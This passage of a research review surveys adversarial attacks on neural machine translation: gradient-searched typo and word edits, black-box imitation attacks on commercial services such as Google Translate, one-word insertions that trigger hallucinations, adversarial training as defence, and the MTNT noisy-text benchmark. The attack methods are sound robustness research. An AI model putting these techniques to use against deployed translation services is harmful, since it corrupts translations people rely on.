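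To measure success, they compare the new translation T_adv with the system's own translation T of the unaltered source. They also construct a perfect result T_p, which is T with only the chosen word changed: to a placeholder in a controlled attack, and to the new word in a targeted one. The attack succeeds if

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. The division is necessary because even a perfect attack lowers BLEU. Suppose T is "the noise kept the children awake all night" and the attacker wants to remove "noise". Replacing only that word gives a BLEU score of 70.7. If the attack also turns "night" into "day", the score is 54.1 and the ratio is 0.77, which passes at α = 0.7 but fails at α = 0.8. The formula makes sense only once the chosen word has gone, since an unchanged translation would score more than 1.

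The measure compares against the system's own output, so it does not depend on whether that output was good, and often it was not. The sentence about Auguste is set in Frankfurt in 1901, but the system translated these as "France" and "1931" even without edits. In the psychotherapist example, it turned a violin maker into a "wizard maker". Ebrahimi and colleagues had trained the system on only 210,000 sentence pairs, so it was probably easier to break than a commercial one.

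### Searched edits against random ones

If the aim was simply to ruin the translation, the search gained surprisingly little. In this test, every word in the German test set received one edit, either at random or by the one-shot method. The system scored about 32 BLEU on clean text, and these scores after the attacks:

| Edit to every word | Random | Chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | 6.87 | 4.50 |
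| Insert a letter | 4.31 | 3.91 |
| Delete a letter | 5.73 | 5.63 |
| Swap two letters | 4.74 | 4.94 |

Random swaps did slightly more damage than swaps chosen with the gradient, and the same happened in Czech. The gradient helped most with replacements, where the new character can be any letter of the alphabet.

Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that an untargeted test is the wrong way to compare attacks on such a brittle system. The number of words edited also matters. Belinkov and Bisk had already shown that random errors in every word reduce BLEU to single figures, so even a perfect search could not lower it much further. A fairer test would have changed one or two words per sentence and compared the damage, but Ebrahimi and colleagues did not report one for untargeted attacks.

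The difference was much clearer for the narrower goals. Controlled attacks, which tried to remove a chosen word from the translation, used greedy search and could change at most 20 per cent of the characters in the text. When the search succeeded on a German sentence, it had changed 1.9 characters on average, whereas random editing needed 6.5. The averages were 1.9 and 7.7 for French, and 1.5 and 5.3 for Czech. The search also sent the German system about 1,900 queries, compared with 7,800 for random editing, but computing and sorting gradients made the running times similar.

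In these averages, an attack counts as successful once the word disappears, even if the rest of the translation is nonsense. But the search also did better when Ebrahimi and colleagues required the rest to stay intact, at every level of α they plotted. An attacker with access to the model can therefore often remove a particular word from the translation with edits that look like a couple of typos.

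Replacing a word in the translation with one the attacker chooses is much harder. To give the attack a chance, the experiments mostly used the word that the system ranked second most likely at that point. With the hundredth most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth as high. One published success changed "competition" to "throwaway" in the translation, but it required changing *Wettbewerb* in the German source to *erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt*, which no reader would recognise either.

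### Training on the most harmful edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained new systems on altered text, as Belinkov and Bisk had done. They used the same lists of human misspellings to decide how often to replace, insert, delete or swap letters. A single edit of one of these four kinds could produce 80 per cent of the misspellings on the German list, 70 per cent of the French and 64 per cent of the Czech. One model trained on random edits in these proportions, and another on edits chosen by gradient. A third, the "ensemble", trained half on gradient-chosen edits and half on Belinkov and Bisk's natural errors and scrambled words. The German results were:

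| Training | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Scrambled | Random edits | Gradient edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 31.81 | 17.24 | 10.36 | 4.20 | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| Natural errors | 24.89 | 32.14 | 10.22 | 4.61 | 7.53 | 5.99 |
| Scrambled + keyboard + natural | 29.22 | 29.78 | 27.83 | 28.88 | 10.30 | 6.14 |
| Random edits | 28.27 | 20.22 | 23.84 | 6.29 | 27.35 | 10.79 |
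| Gradient edits | 31.81 | 21.72 | 26.23 | 7.75 | 27.38 | 26.51 |
| Ensemble | 31.54 | 31.11 | 23.91 | 28.95 | 26.38 | 25.06 |

Training on gradient-chosen edits protected models against such edits much better. It did not lower the score on clean German text, and the one-shot method kept training time to about three times the usual. In the last column, some of the models faced these edits on top of the noise they had trained on, so the scores are not quite comparable, but the gap between 10.79 and 26.51 is too large for that to matter much.

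Both training and testing used the one-shot attack, so it is unclear how well the protection would hold against a stronger attacker. In *HotFlip*, similar training made the topic classifier more robust, but an attacker using beam search still fooled it in 69 per cent of cases, down from 98 per cent.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also argued that training a system on harder edits prepares it for milder noise, including real misspellings. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, although training on gradient-chosen edits recovered more of the loss from natural errors than training on random edits did in German, French and Czech. On German, natural errors had lowered the original system's score by 14.6 BLEU points. Training on gradient-chosen edits recovered 31 per cent of that loss, and training on random edits recovered 20 per cent. The figures were 24 and 13 per cent for French, and 16 and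 5 per cent for Czech.

But Ebrahimi and colleagues found that they had to mix clean sentences into the training text when they used gradient-chosen edits. The model trained on random edits followed Belinkov and Bisk's recipe, which apparently left clean sentences out, and it scored 3.5 points lower on clean German text. Natural errors lowered its score by 8.1 points from its clean score, compared with 10.1 points for the model trained on gradient-chosen edits. The same was true for French and Czech. The second model's advantage on natural errors may therefore come from the clean sentences, with the choice of edits contributing little or nothing.

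*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* supports the same conclusion, since training on random errors alone recovered between 20 and 50 per cent of the loss. The ensemble did far better on natural errors, but its training data used misspellings from the same list as the test, a weakness shared by Belinkov and Bisk's experiment.

### When the edit changes the meaning

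These attacks all rest on the assumption that the edit preserves the source's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues ban edits that produce another known word, but this does not guarantee that the meaning survives, because the new string may be meaningless. For example, a system cannot reasonably be expected to translate *erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt* as "competition".

*HotFlip* included a test in which crowd workers sorted 600 news stories by topic, half of them altered so that the classifier got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5 per cent on the clean stories and 85.7 per cent on the altered ones. The character edits evidently left the topic clear, but a reader can recognise a sports story without understanding every word, so the test doesn't show that the altered stories were still clear enough to translate.

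The problem is worse when attackers replace whole words. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacked an English–German system by searching for small changes to the word vectors that would produce a desired output. It used a penalty to keep most words unchanged and moved each altered vector to that of a real word. Changing an average of 1.8 words per sentence forced a chosen German keyword into the translations of all 500 sentences. Changing an average of 3.5 words produced a translation that differed from the original translation at every position in 89 per cent of cases.

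These success rates are less alarming given how much the edits changed the sentences. "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". To get the German for "dog sits" into a translation about men in swim trunks, the program wrote "dog Leon comes" into the English sentence. The sentences averaged only 11.5 words, so 3.5 changes altered nearly a third of the text. Cheng, Yi and colleagues checked whether their edits preserved meaning, but they used a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and they tested sentences from a different task, summarising news. Such a test would probably not catch the change from "splashing" to "unionists".

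### A test for both sides of the translation

Michel and colleagues set out to fix this in 2019 with their criterion that source similarity and damage to the translation must add up to more than 1. They score the damage as the relative fall in the translation's similarity to the reference:

d = [s(y, y_M) − s(y, ŷ_M)] / s(y, y_M)

Here y is the reference, y_M the translation of the original source and ŷ_M the translation of the altered source. The value of d is 0 if the similarity does not fall. An attack that lowers the translation's score by 30 per cent succeeds if the altered source is 80 per cent similar to the original, but not if it is only 60 per cent similar.

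To find out which automatic score best captures similarity of meaning, they asked people to rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations and references. The scale ran from 0 ("completely different" or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, both well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements. ChrF's correlation with the ratings was 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU. METEOR, an older metric that gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems, had a correlation of 0.44 in French and 0.48 in English, where it was not significantly worse than chrF.

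Michel and colleagues then compared three versions of a gradient attack that replaces whole words (or subwords, if the system reads those). It uses the same estimate as for letters, with the difference between two word vectors in place of a flip. The unconstrained version can choose any word in the vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour version can choose only among the ten words whose vectors are closest to the original's. The typo version swaps letters inside the word, or repeats its last letter if swapping does not work, and the result must not be a known word. For the French question *Pourquoi faire cela ?* ("Why do this?"), the three attacks changed *Pourquoi* as follows:

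- Unconstrained: *construisant* ("building")
- Nearest neighbour: *interrogez* ("interrogate")
- Typo: *Puorquoi*

Only the typo leaves the question intact. Words with similar vectors often appear in similar contexts, but that does not make them synonyms.

They made three replacements per sentence in TED talks from French, German and Czech, and tested both a recurrent network and a transformer. These are the results for French, with all scores multiplied by 100, so an attack succeeds on average if the sum is above 100:

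| System | Attack | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, words | Unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| Recurrent, words | Nearest neighbour | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| Recurrent, words | Typo | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |
| Transformer, subwords | Unconstrained | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.93 |
| Transformer, subwords | Nearest neighbour | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.17 |
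| Transformer, subwords | Typo | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.84 |

The unconstrained attack did the most damage to the translation, but it damaged the source about as much. Only the typo attack averaged above 100 for every system and language.

ChrF favours typos because it compares runs of letters. *Puorquoi* shares several with *Pourquoi*, while a perfect synonym might share none. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this and report that METEOR rated the nearest-neighbour sources as more similar than the typos in Czech and German, though not in French. ChrF also correlated less well with human judgments on typos alone (0.38). The ranking of the two constrained attacks therefore depends partly on the metric.

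One of their examples shows how rough the criterion can be for a single sentence. The attack changed *C'était en Juillet 1969* to *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969*, and the translation went from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." Most French readers would understand the sentence despite the two typos, and the translation has lost the month. Yet the attack counts as a failure, with a source similarity of 54 and a damage score of zero. The source similarity is low because the sentence is short. The damage is zero because the reference begins with "This is", so the broken translation matches it at least as well as the good one did.

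As an average over a test set, the criterion is more useful, and a training experiment supports the idea behind it. Michel and colleagues trained their word-based recurrent system on a weighted mixture of clean and attacked sentences, where α is the weight of the attacked ones:

Loss = (1 − α) × loss(original source, y) + α × loss(altered source, y)

| Training on French | BLEU on clean text | Damage from a typo attack |
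|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 35.28 | 23.60 |
| Unconstrained attack, α = 1 | 33.96 | 25.67 |
| Typo attack, α = 1 | 35.33 | 15.72 |
| Unconstrained attack, α = 0.5 | 35.25 | 24.92 |
| Typo attack, α = 0.5 | 35.63 | 16.08 |

Training on typos reduced the damage by about a third without lowering the score on clean text. Training on unconstrained edits did not help, and with α = 1 it lowered the clean score. This would be expected if those edits change the meaning, because the system would then be learning wrong translations, such as "Why do this?" for "building do this?"

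The result may not apply as well to other systems. This one processes whole words, so it replaces every typo with the same "unknown" placeholder. In effect, it learned to predict a missing word from the rest of the sentence. A subword system has more to learn because it splits each typo into a different set of misleading pieces.

### Word-level searches after 2018

In 2019 two groups looked for better ways to replace words. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, wanted to make systems less sensitive to small changes in the input and to improve translation of clean text. For a quarter of the source words, a language model proposes ten replacements that fit the context. The program then picks the one whose vector lies closest to the direction that increases the loss. The inputs are "doubly" adversarial because the program also alters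 the earlier target words given to the decoder during training, so that it learns to recover from its own mistakes.

On clean text, the method improved on a standard transformer by up to 2.8 BLEU points for Chinese–English news and 1.6 for English–German. Most of the improvement came from altering the target sentences. On the Chinese–English validation set, the standard system scored 44.59, and training the language models alongside it raised this to 45.08. Adding only the sources altered by the search for harmful edits made little difference, bringing the score to 45.23. Adding only the altered targets brought it to 46.26, and adding both brought it to 46.95.

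The system also held up somewhat better when a program replaced 15 per cent of the source words with similar ones, losing 7.1 points compared with 8.9 for the standard transformer. The test did not include misspellings. A language model also does not guarantee that a replacement keeps the meaning, because "good" and "bad" fit most of the same sentences. The paper's opening example replaces the Chinese word for "he" with the word for "she", which should change the translation. The output was wrong in other ways too ("one of her handicapped people"), but training on the new source paired with the old reference would teach the system to translate "she" as "he".

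Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, dealt with meaning more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a program that goes through a sentence from left to right and either keeps each word or replaces it with one that has a similar vector. A second network checks whether the altered source still matches the reference translation. If it finds that the sentences in a batch no longer match, the attempt ends with a penalty. If the attempt reaches the end, the program receives a reward for the fall in BLEU. The attack needs the system's outputs and word vectors but no gradients, and once trained, it needs no reference translations.

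One of their examples shows the difference the second network can make. In the Chinese source, 40 million voters will choose the seventh president of the French Fifth Republic from 16 candidates. A gradient search like that of Michel and colleagues, allowed to change 40 per cent of the words, turned 16 into 6 and "president" into "foreign minister". The system translated these changes correctly. The trained program instead wrote "fifth" and "seventh" with the digits 5 and 7 in place of Chinese numerals, and used a different counting word for people. A reader would notice no change in meaning, but in the new translation voters elect "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic".

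The human ratings were less one-sided, because a gradient search limited to fewer edits did much better. On a word-based transformer, Zou and colleagues' method lowered BLEU from 41.2 to 33.7, and people rated the altered sources 3.7 out of 5 on average for similarity of meaning. A gradient search that changed 20 per cent of the words did about the same damage but was rated 3.2. On a subword transformer, the gradient search was rated slightly higher, at 3.9 against 3.8, for nearly identical damage. The new method's main practical advantages were that it produced examples much faster and did not need the number of edits to be set in advance.

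Further training on these examples raised the subword system's score on attacked text from 35.5 to 40.3 and lowered its score on clean text by half a point. The attacked text came from the same program as the training examples, so the gain mostly shows that the system learned to resist that particular attack. On a separate set of talks, its score rose by 0.5 points (from 11.3 to 11.7, both rounded).

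### Attacks on systems with hidden parameters

An edit that damages one translation system often damages another, so keeping parameters private may not protect commercial services from gradient attacks. When Zou and colleagues attacked a subword transformer with a program they had trained against a recurrent network, BLEU fell to 33.1, lower than the 35.5 from the program trained against the transformer itself.

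*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) applied gradient-based search to real translation services. The attacker sends many sentences to a service and trains a copy on the translations that come back. The attacker then uses the copy's gradients to search for harmful edits and tries them on the original service. In April 2020, Google correctly translated "Save me it's over 100°F" into German, but when the temperature was changed to 102°F, it produced "über 22°C" ("over 22°C") instead of about 39°C. The edit changes the meaning of the source slightly, but the translation is wrong for the edited sentence too.

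Later papers differ on how serious the threat is. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) used a language model to keep the altered source fluent and close to the original, and still found severe damage, including in systems that were not used to create the attack. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found modern systems only slightly vulnerable, with character edits doing the most harm. Gradient search has also been used to build harder tests, as in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026), which rewrites text to be fluent but difficult to translate.

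## Inserting one random word, and translations unrelated to the source (2018–2023)

A gradient search is a precise way to find a harmful edit. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used a cruder one. These researchers at Google inserted one extra word into a sentence, translated the result, and compared it with the translation of the original. Sometimes the new translation had no connection to the source, and they called this a hallucination. (Later papers cite the study as Lee et al., after Katherine Lee, another of its authors.)

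Their main system was a small recurrent network with one encoder layer and two decoder layers. *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on this research, gives results for a German–English test set. When the system always chose the most probable next word, an inserted word could make it hallucinate on 73 per cent of the sentences. With a beam search over partial translations, the figure was 48 per cent. A tiny transformer hallucinated on 15 per cent, although its translations of clean text were slightly worse.

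The inserted words came from lists of 100 common, 100 mid-frequency and 100 rare words, plus punctuation marks. They could go at the beginning of a sentence, at the end, just before the end, or somewhere in the middle. If the researchers tried every combination, each sentence had more than 1,200 chances to fail, so the 73 per cent would be closer to a worst case than to the effect of inserting one random word.

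The notes are inconsistent about where an inserted word does the most harm, describing the beginning of the sentence as both the least and the most effective place. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, interpreted the same experiments as showing that the beginning is the most reliable place. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) supports their interpretation with a test on 200 Romanian sentences, in which a placeholder for an unknown word did less harm the later it appeared. A frequent word was less likely to cause a hallucination in that test, but according to the notes, a common word at the beginning is the most reliable trigger. The most harmful kind of word probably varies between systems.

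Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the decoder was unstable and that small initial differences grew with every word it produced. They tried to stabilise it by tying its initial state to the encoder's final state, and by replacing its recurrent units with a type that cannot behave chaotically. The replacement units made hallucinations more frequent. Raunak and colleagues judge this line of work inconclusive.

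Training on sentences with inserted words worked much better. It doubled the training set and significantly reduced hallucinations, but mainly for the kinds of words and the positions covered in training. Belinkov and Bisk had found the same pattern with misspellings.

### The test, step by step

Raunak and colleagues restate the test in a simpler form, with insertions only at the beginning:

1. Translate the original sentence and compare the result with the reference. Continue only if the adjusted BLEU score is above 0.09.
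2. Put one common word in front of the source and translate again.
3. Compare the new translation with the first one. If the adjusted BLEU score is below 0.01, record a hallucination.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next word on the list.

The first threshold excludes sentences that the system could not translate anyway. Adjusted BLEU ignores sequences of three and four words, and gives single words a weight of 1 and pairs a weight of 0.8. On a scale from 0 to 1, this means

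adjusted BLEU = BP × p₁ × p₂^0.8

Take an invented example, the German sentence *Der Lärm hielt die Kinder die ganze Nacht wach*, with the reference "the noise kept the children awake all night":

| Source | Translation | Compared with | Adjusted BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the noise kept the children up all night | Reference | 0.67 |
| *und* ("and") in front | and the noise kept the children up all night | First translation | 0.80 |
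| *wir* ("we") in front | we will vote on the report tomorrow | First translation | 0 |

The sentence passes the first threshold easily. Inserting *und* does no harm, but inserting *wir* produces a translation that shares only the word "the" with the original translation. Because the two translations have no pair of words in common, the score is zero and the result counts as a hallucination.

The second threshold is very strict. If both translations have the same length and fewer than 20 words, a single shared pair such as "of the" is enough to lift the score above 0.01, so the test will miss some hallucinations. It can also raise false alarms, because it doesn't check whether the output is fluent or even in the right language, and German text left untranslated would usually score zero.

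### Memorised sentences

Raunak and colleagues proposed that the sentences most likely to produce hallucinations are those the network has memorised. The idea comes from research on classifiers, which suggests that networks memorise some rare examples because the training data contains too few similar ones. An extra word might then stop the network from recognising the sentence.

To measure memorisation, they compared models that had trained on a sentence pair i with models that had not:

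mem(i) = average chrF on i with i in the training set − average chrF on i without it

They trained ten transformers on random subsets of a German–English corpus, each with about 101,000 of the 160,000 sentence pairs. On average, a given pair was missing from fewer than four of the ten subsets, so the memorisation values are rough estimates. One of the most memorised pairs was *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam* and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", with a value of 0.94. Since chrF runs from 0 to 1 here, the models trained on this pair must have averaged at least 0.94 on it, and the others at most 0.06.

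Raunak and colleagues then took the 100 most memorised training sentences and 100 random ones from the rest, and put each of 30 common words in front of every sentence. They repeated the comparison with two other measures of memorisation, BLEU and the share of models whose output matched the reference exactly:

| Measure of memorisation | Memorised sentences with a hallucination | Random sentences with a hallucination | Hallucinations in total, memorised | Hallucinations in total, random |
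|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 | 431 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 | 180 | 2 |
| Exact match | 8 | 4 | 30 | 5 |

Chance cannot explain a difference of 51 to 1. The number of hallucinations also rose steadily as the sample was restricted to sentences with higher memorisation values. But even among the most memorised sentences, only about one insertion in seven caused a hallucination.

With exact match, the difference between 8 and 4 could easily be due to chance. Raunak and colleagues attribute the weaker result to this coarse measure, which gives no credit for a translation that is almost identical to the reference. Their explanation is plausible, since each average includes only a few models.

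Part of the difference under chrF may also come from how the sentences were selected. A high memorisation value means that models that have never seen the sentence produce translations very unlike the reference. If an extra word merely stops a system from recognising the sentence, its output should resemble the translations from those models. "Yum, yum, yum, yum" would be a good translation of the *mjam* sentence, but it shares no word pair with the "gobble" version and would count as a hallucination. The paper gives only the number of hallucinations, so it is hard to tell how many were good translations like this one.

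The larger limitation is that all of these sentences came from the training data. Agarwal and colleagues induced hallucinations on 73 per cent of their test sentences, which their system had never seen and so could not have memorised, compared with 1 per cent of random training sentences here. They used a different network and probably many more insertions, which may account for some of the gap. Memorisation helps to explain which training sentences are fragile, but it cannot explain hallucinations on new sentences.

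The corpus was also small. Raunak and colleagues expect the effect to persist in larger ones because every corpus contains many rare expressions, but they did not test this.

### Hallucinations without an inserted word

Systems sometimes hallucinate on unaltered text. Raunak and colleagues call these natural hallucinations, as distinct from hallucinations under perturbation, and divide them into two types. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. One of their systems translated a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks as a passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination repeats itself. For a sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas in 1995, the output used the phrase "has been in" three times and never mentioned pizza. Char2char had produced similar repetition on the scrambled Cambridge text, and other systems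 later did so on Japanese Reddit comments.

Raunak and colleagues traced natural hallucinations to bad training data. They added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to the same German–English corpus, about 12 per cent of the total, arranging them differently in each experiment. In one, 21 English sentences appeared 1,000 times each, each time paired with a different, unrelated German sentence. When they tested the system on 21 unseen German sentences, 8 of the translations were exact copies of English training sentences. In another, 21 German sentences appeared 1,000 times each, with a different English sentence every time. The system then produced oscillatory output for 16 of the 21.

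The samples are tiny, and the second test reused the corrupted training sentences. But in both cases BLEU on the ordinary test set stayed within half a point of the original 33.65, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

### Insertions compared with misspellings and capital letters

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, compared three kinds of edit on an English–Chinese transformer trained on 18 million sentence pairs. They started from 50,000 training pairs, kept cases where the original sentence had 30 subwords and a reasonable translation, and excluded outputs that just copied the source. This left 1,307 hallucinations from inserting a word at the beginning, 623 from deleting random letters, and 270 from capitalising the first letter of random words.

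Inserting a word thus produced unrelated translations about twice as often as misspellings did and five times as often as capital letters did. The ranking is only approximate because the edits differ in strength. The misspelling test could alter several words in a sentence, while the insertion test added only one. In one misspelling example, an English passage about Republicans Abroad and the value of each vote lost five letters, and the Chinese output stated that administrators may keep or delete any comments under their jurisdiction. This looks like a website notice that the system may have memorised from its training data.

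Xu and colleagues also examined which source words influenced the output. They used a method that divides the credit for each new word among the source words and the words already produced, in shares that add up to 1. When the system hallucinated, the source's total share was slightly higher than in normal translation. The credit went to a few source words, mostly near the beginning, even when the edits were elsewhere. It also stayed on the same words throughout, whereas in normal translation it shifted as the output progressed.

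*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reported that a system largely ignored the source while hallucinating. But its experiment inserted a placeholder for an unknown word into the translation produced so far and left the source unchanged, which could well cause a different kind of failure than changing the source would.

The patterns that Xu and colleagues found also helped detect natural hallucinations. They trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on hallucinations that their edits had caused. Given one natural hallucination and one other translation, the classifier ranked the hallucination as more suspicious 91 per cent of the time for German–English and 96.5 per cent for English–Chinese. The two kinds of hallucination therefore seem to share something inside the network, even if their causes differ.

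### Large multilingual systems

The studies described so far used fairly small systems, each built for one pair of languages. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested M2M, a family of models that translate between 100 languages, along with ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also tested SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M model. They made the same three kinds of edit as Xu and colleagues to English sentences from Wikipedia, and translated the sentences into 31 languages.

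Hallucinations under perturbation turned out to be rare. An earlier version of the study by Guerreiro and colleagues, without GPT-4, gives these average rates, grouped by how much training data the target languages have:

| System | Little data (7 languages) | Medium (19 languages) | Much data (5 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
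| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |

These figures are shares of translations, so they are not comparable with the 73 per cent from 2018, which is the share of sentences that at least one insertion could break. Guerreiro and colleagues also considered only sentences that every system had translated acceptably, and kept the best fifth of those. This makes the comparison between systems fairer but excludes the harder sentences, where an edit might do more damage.

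The test worked well when it required a score of at least 9 before the edit and at most 3 after it, on a BLEU-type scale of 0 to 100. People checked over 200 translations in ten language pairs and found content unrelated to the source in more than 85 per cent of the hallucinations that the test had flagged.

The language models failed in different ways. Their hallucinations were often text in the wrong language, output that continued long after the translation should have ended, or refusals to translate. In one case, the model replied that the source was an English sentence, so "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese". Asking the model again nearly always produced a proper translation, so a failure did not mean that it couldn't translate the sentence.

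Natural hallucinations were a much bigger problem for the M2M models. On average, 11 to 15 per cent of translations between English and languages with little training data were hallucinations, compared with at most 0.025 per cent for languages with plenty of data. A few very bad language pairs account for much of this, since the median for the largest model was only 2.2 per cent. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and Guerreiro and colleagues found exact copies of toxic hallucinations among the reference translations in the training data. This agrees with what Raunak and colleagues had seen in their small experiment.

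Using a larger model of the same family often did little to help with detached hallucinations, probably because it was trained on the same data. Switching to a model from another family improved the translations and almost eliminated oscillatory hallucinations.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the one-word insertion test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Recent studies instead measure natural hallucinations or collect difficult examples.

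Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, translated about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. ALMA-7B-R, a language model specialised in translation, hallucinated on 0.127 per cent of them, and NLLB, a conventional multilingual system, on 1.74 per cent. Chinese accounts for most of that difference. Across the other four languages, the rates work out to roughly 0.04 per cent for ALMA-7B-R and 0.15 per cent for NLLB.

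Between 58 and 86 per cent of ALMA's hallucinations were oscillatory, depending on the language. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals made them more likely in some languages, though none had a significant effect in German or Icelandic. The English sentence seems to matter less than its combination with the target language. In one sample, 2,178 sentences caused hallucinations in Chinese, but at most 17 of them also did so in any other single language.

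Tang and colleagues then reduced ALMA's average hallucination rate to 0.005 per cent by training it to prefer good translations to its own hallucinations. The same automatic detector selected the training examples and measured the result, which could exaggerate the improvement, but a separate check for repeated phrases also showed an improvement.

Hallucination rates are much higher on HalloMTBench, a set of 5,435 examples that Wu, Liu and colleagues built to expose hallucinations (*Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, 2025). The 17 language models they tested hallucinated on between 33 and nearly 60 per cent of the examples, according to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*. GPT-4o-mini did best, followed closely by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. These rates are a poor guide to everyday translation because the examples are deliberately difficult. Newer models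 have also replaced the ones tested. *HAT*, a 2026 dataset of 350,959 examples in 38 language pairs, may be a better basis for training and comparing detectors. Professional translators marked its hallucinated passages.

Wu and colleagues distinguish between detachment from the source and detachment from the instruction. This distinction fits the failures that Guerreiro and colleagues had seen in ChatGPT, since a language model may interpret a sentence correctly and still not translate it. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) provides some evidence for this in Gemma 2, a small language model made by Google. In examples from four language pairs where the model had failed to follow the instruction to translate, strengthening a single internal feature made it produce the correct translation.

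## MTNT, a benchmark of Reddit comments (2018)

*MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018), short for Machine Translation of Noisy Text, is a collection of Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese, with professional translations. The comments were already noisy when they were collected, whereas scrambled letters, edits found by search and inserted words are all changes that researchers make to clean text. Even the real misspellings that Belinkov and Bisk used were added to clean TED talks.

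The MTNT paper opens with an invented comment, "#nlproc is actualy f\*ing hARD tbh", followed by an emoji. A spell-checker could correct *actualy*, but the comment also contains a hashtag, a masked swear word, stray capitals and an abbreviation of "to be honest". In May 2018, Google Translate treated the swear word as a verb describing an ongoing action ("en train de f \* ing") and shortened *tbh* to *hb*.

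### Kinds of noise in online comments

Michel and Neubig considered tests with scrambled and misspelled words a good first step, but too narrow to cover the way people write online. They listed the kinds of noise they had found on Reddit:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spelling and typing errors | *recieve*; *could of* for *could have*; French *tant* for *temps* |
| Missing, added or repeated words | *j'aime pas* for *je n'aime pas*; *moi je pense* for *je pense* |
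| Grammatical errors | *a tons of*; *there are less people* |
| Spoken forms | *wanna*; *chais pas* for *je ne sais pas* ("I don't know") |
| Internet slang | *smh* ("shaking my head"); French *mdr* and Japanese *w*, both for laughter |
| Names, with or without capitals | *reddit* |
| Dialect | African American Vernacular English, Scottish, Québécois, Kansai Japanese |
| Code switching (mixing languages) | *This is so kawaii*; *C'est trop mainstream* |
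| Jargon | *upvote*, *downvote*, *sub* |
| Emojis and other special characters | hearts, faces |
| Profanity, sometimes masked | *f\*ck*, *m\*rde* |

Many of these forms are deliberate. People who write *chais pas* usually know how to spell *je ne sais pas*. These forms can also change a word much more than a typo does. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* gives the example of *catholique* shortened to *catho*, which removes half the letters. Shortening words this way is common in informal French, so training on random letter errors is unlikely to prepare a system for it.

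Michel and Neubig also argued that translating noisy text is harder than adapting a system to a new subject. Adaptation mostly means learning new translations for certain words, such as *sub*, which on Reddit is short for "subreddit", one of the site's communities. In noisy text, the same word can also appear in several spellings, and writers leave out words that the grammar requires.

### How the comments were chosen

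The English comments came from all of Reddit between 27 and 29 March 2018. French and Japanese comments are much rarer, so Michel and Neubig collected them over several months from three French-speaking and five Japanese-speaking communities. One of the French communities, r/rance, is a satirical offshoot of r/france.

Most comments contain little noise. To find the noisy ones, Michel and Neubig compared them with clean text of the kind used to train translation systems: 5.85 million sentences in English, 40.86 million in French and 4.19 million in Japanese. The selection had five steps:

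1. Discard comments that contain a web address, come from an account with "bot" or "AutoModerator" in its name, or are probably in another language. In a trial, these rules caught about 14 per cent of the English comments and 7 per cent of the French and Japanese ones.
2. In English and French, keep only comments with at least one word that never occurs in the clean text. Japanese skipped this step because its clean text was not divided into words.
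3. Keep only comments that a language model trained on the clean text finds very improbable.
4. Remove the extremes. In English, these were the most improbable 5 per cent of the remaining comments, to get rid of things like pictures made of characters, and the least improbable 30 per cent.
5. Remove duplicates and pick 15,000 comments per language at random.

The language model in step 3 splits text into subwords and predicts each one from the four before it. A line of n subwords u₁ … u_n gets the score

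score = (1/n) × Σ log p(u_i | u_{i−4}, …, u_{i−1})

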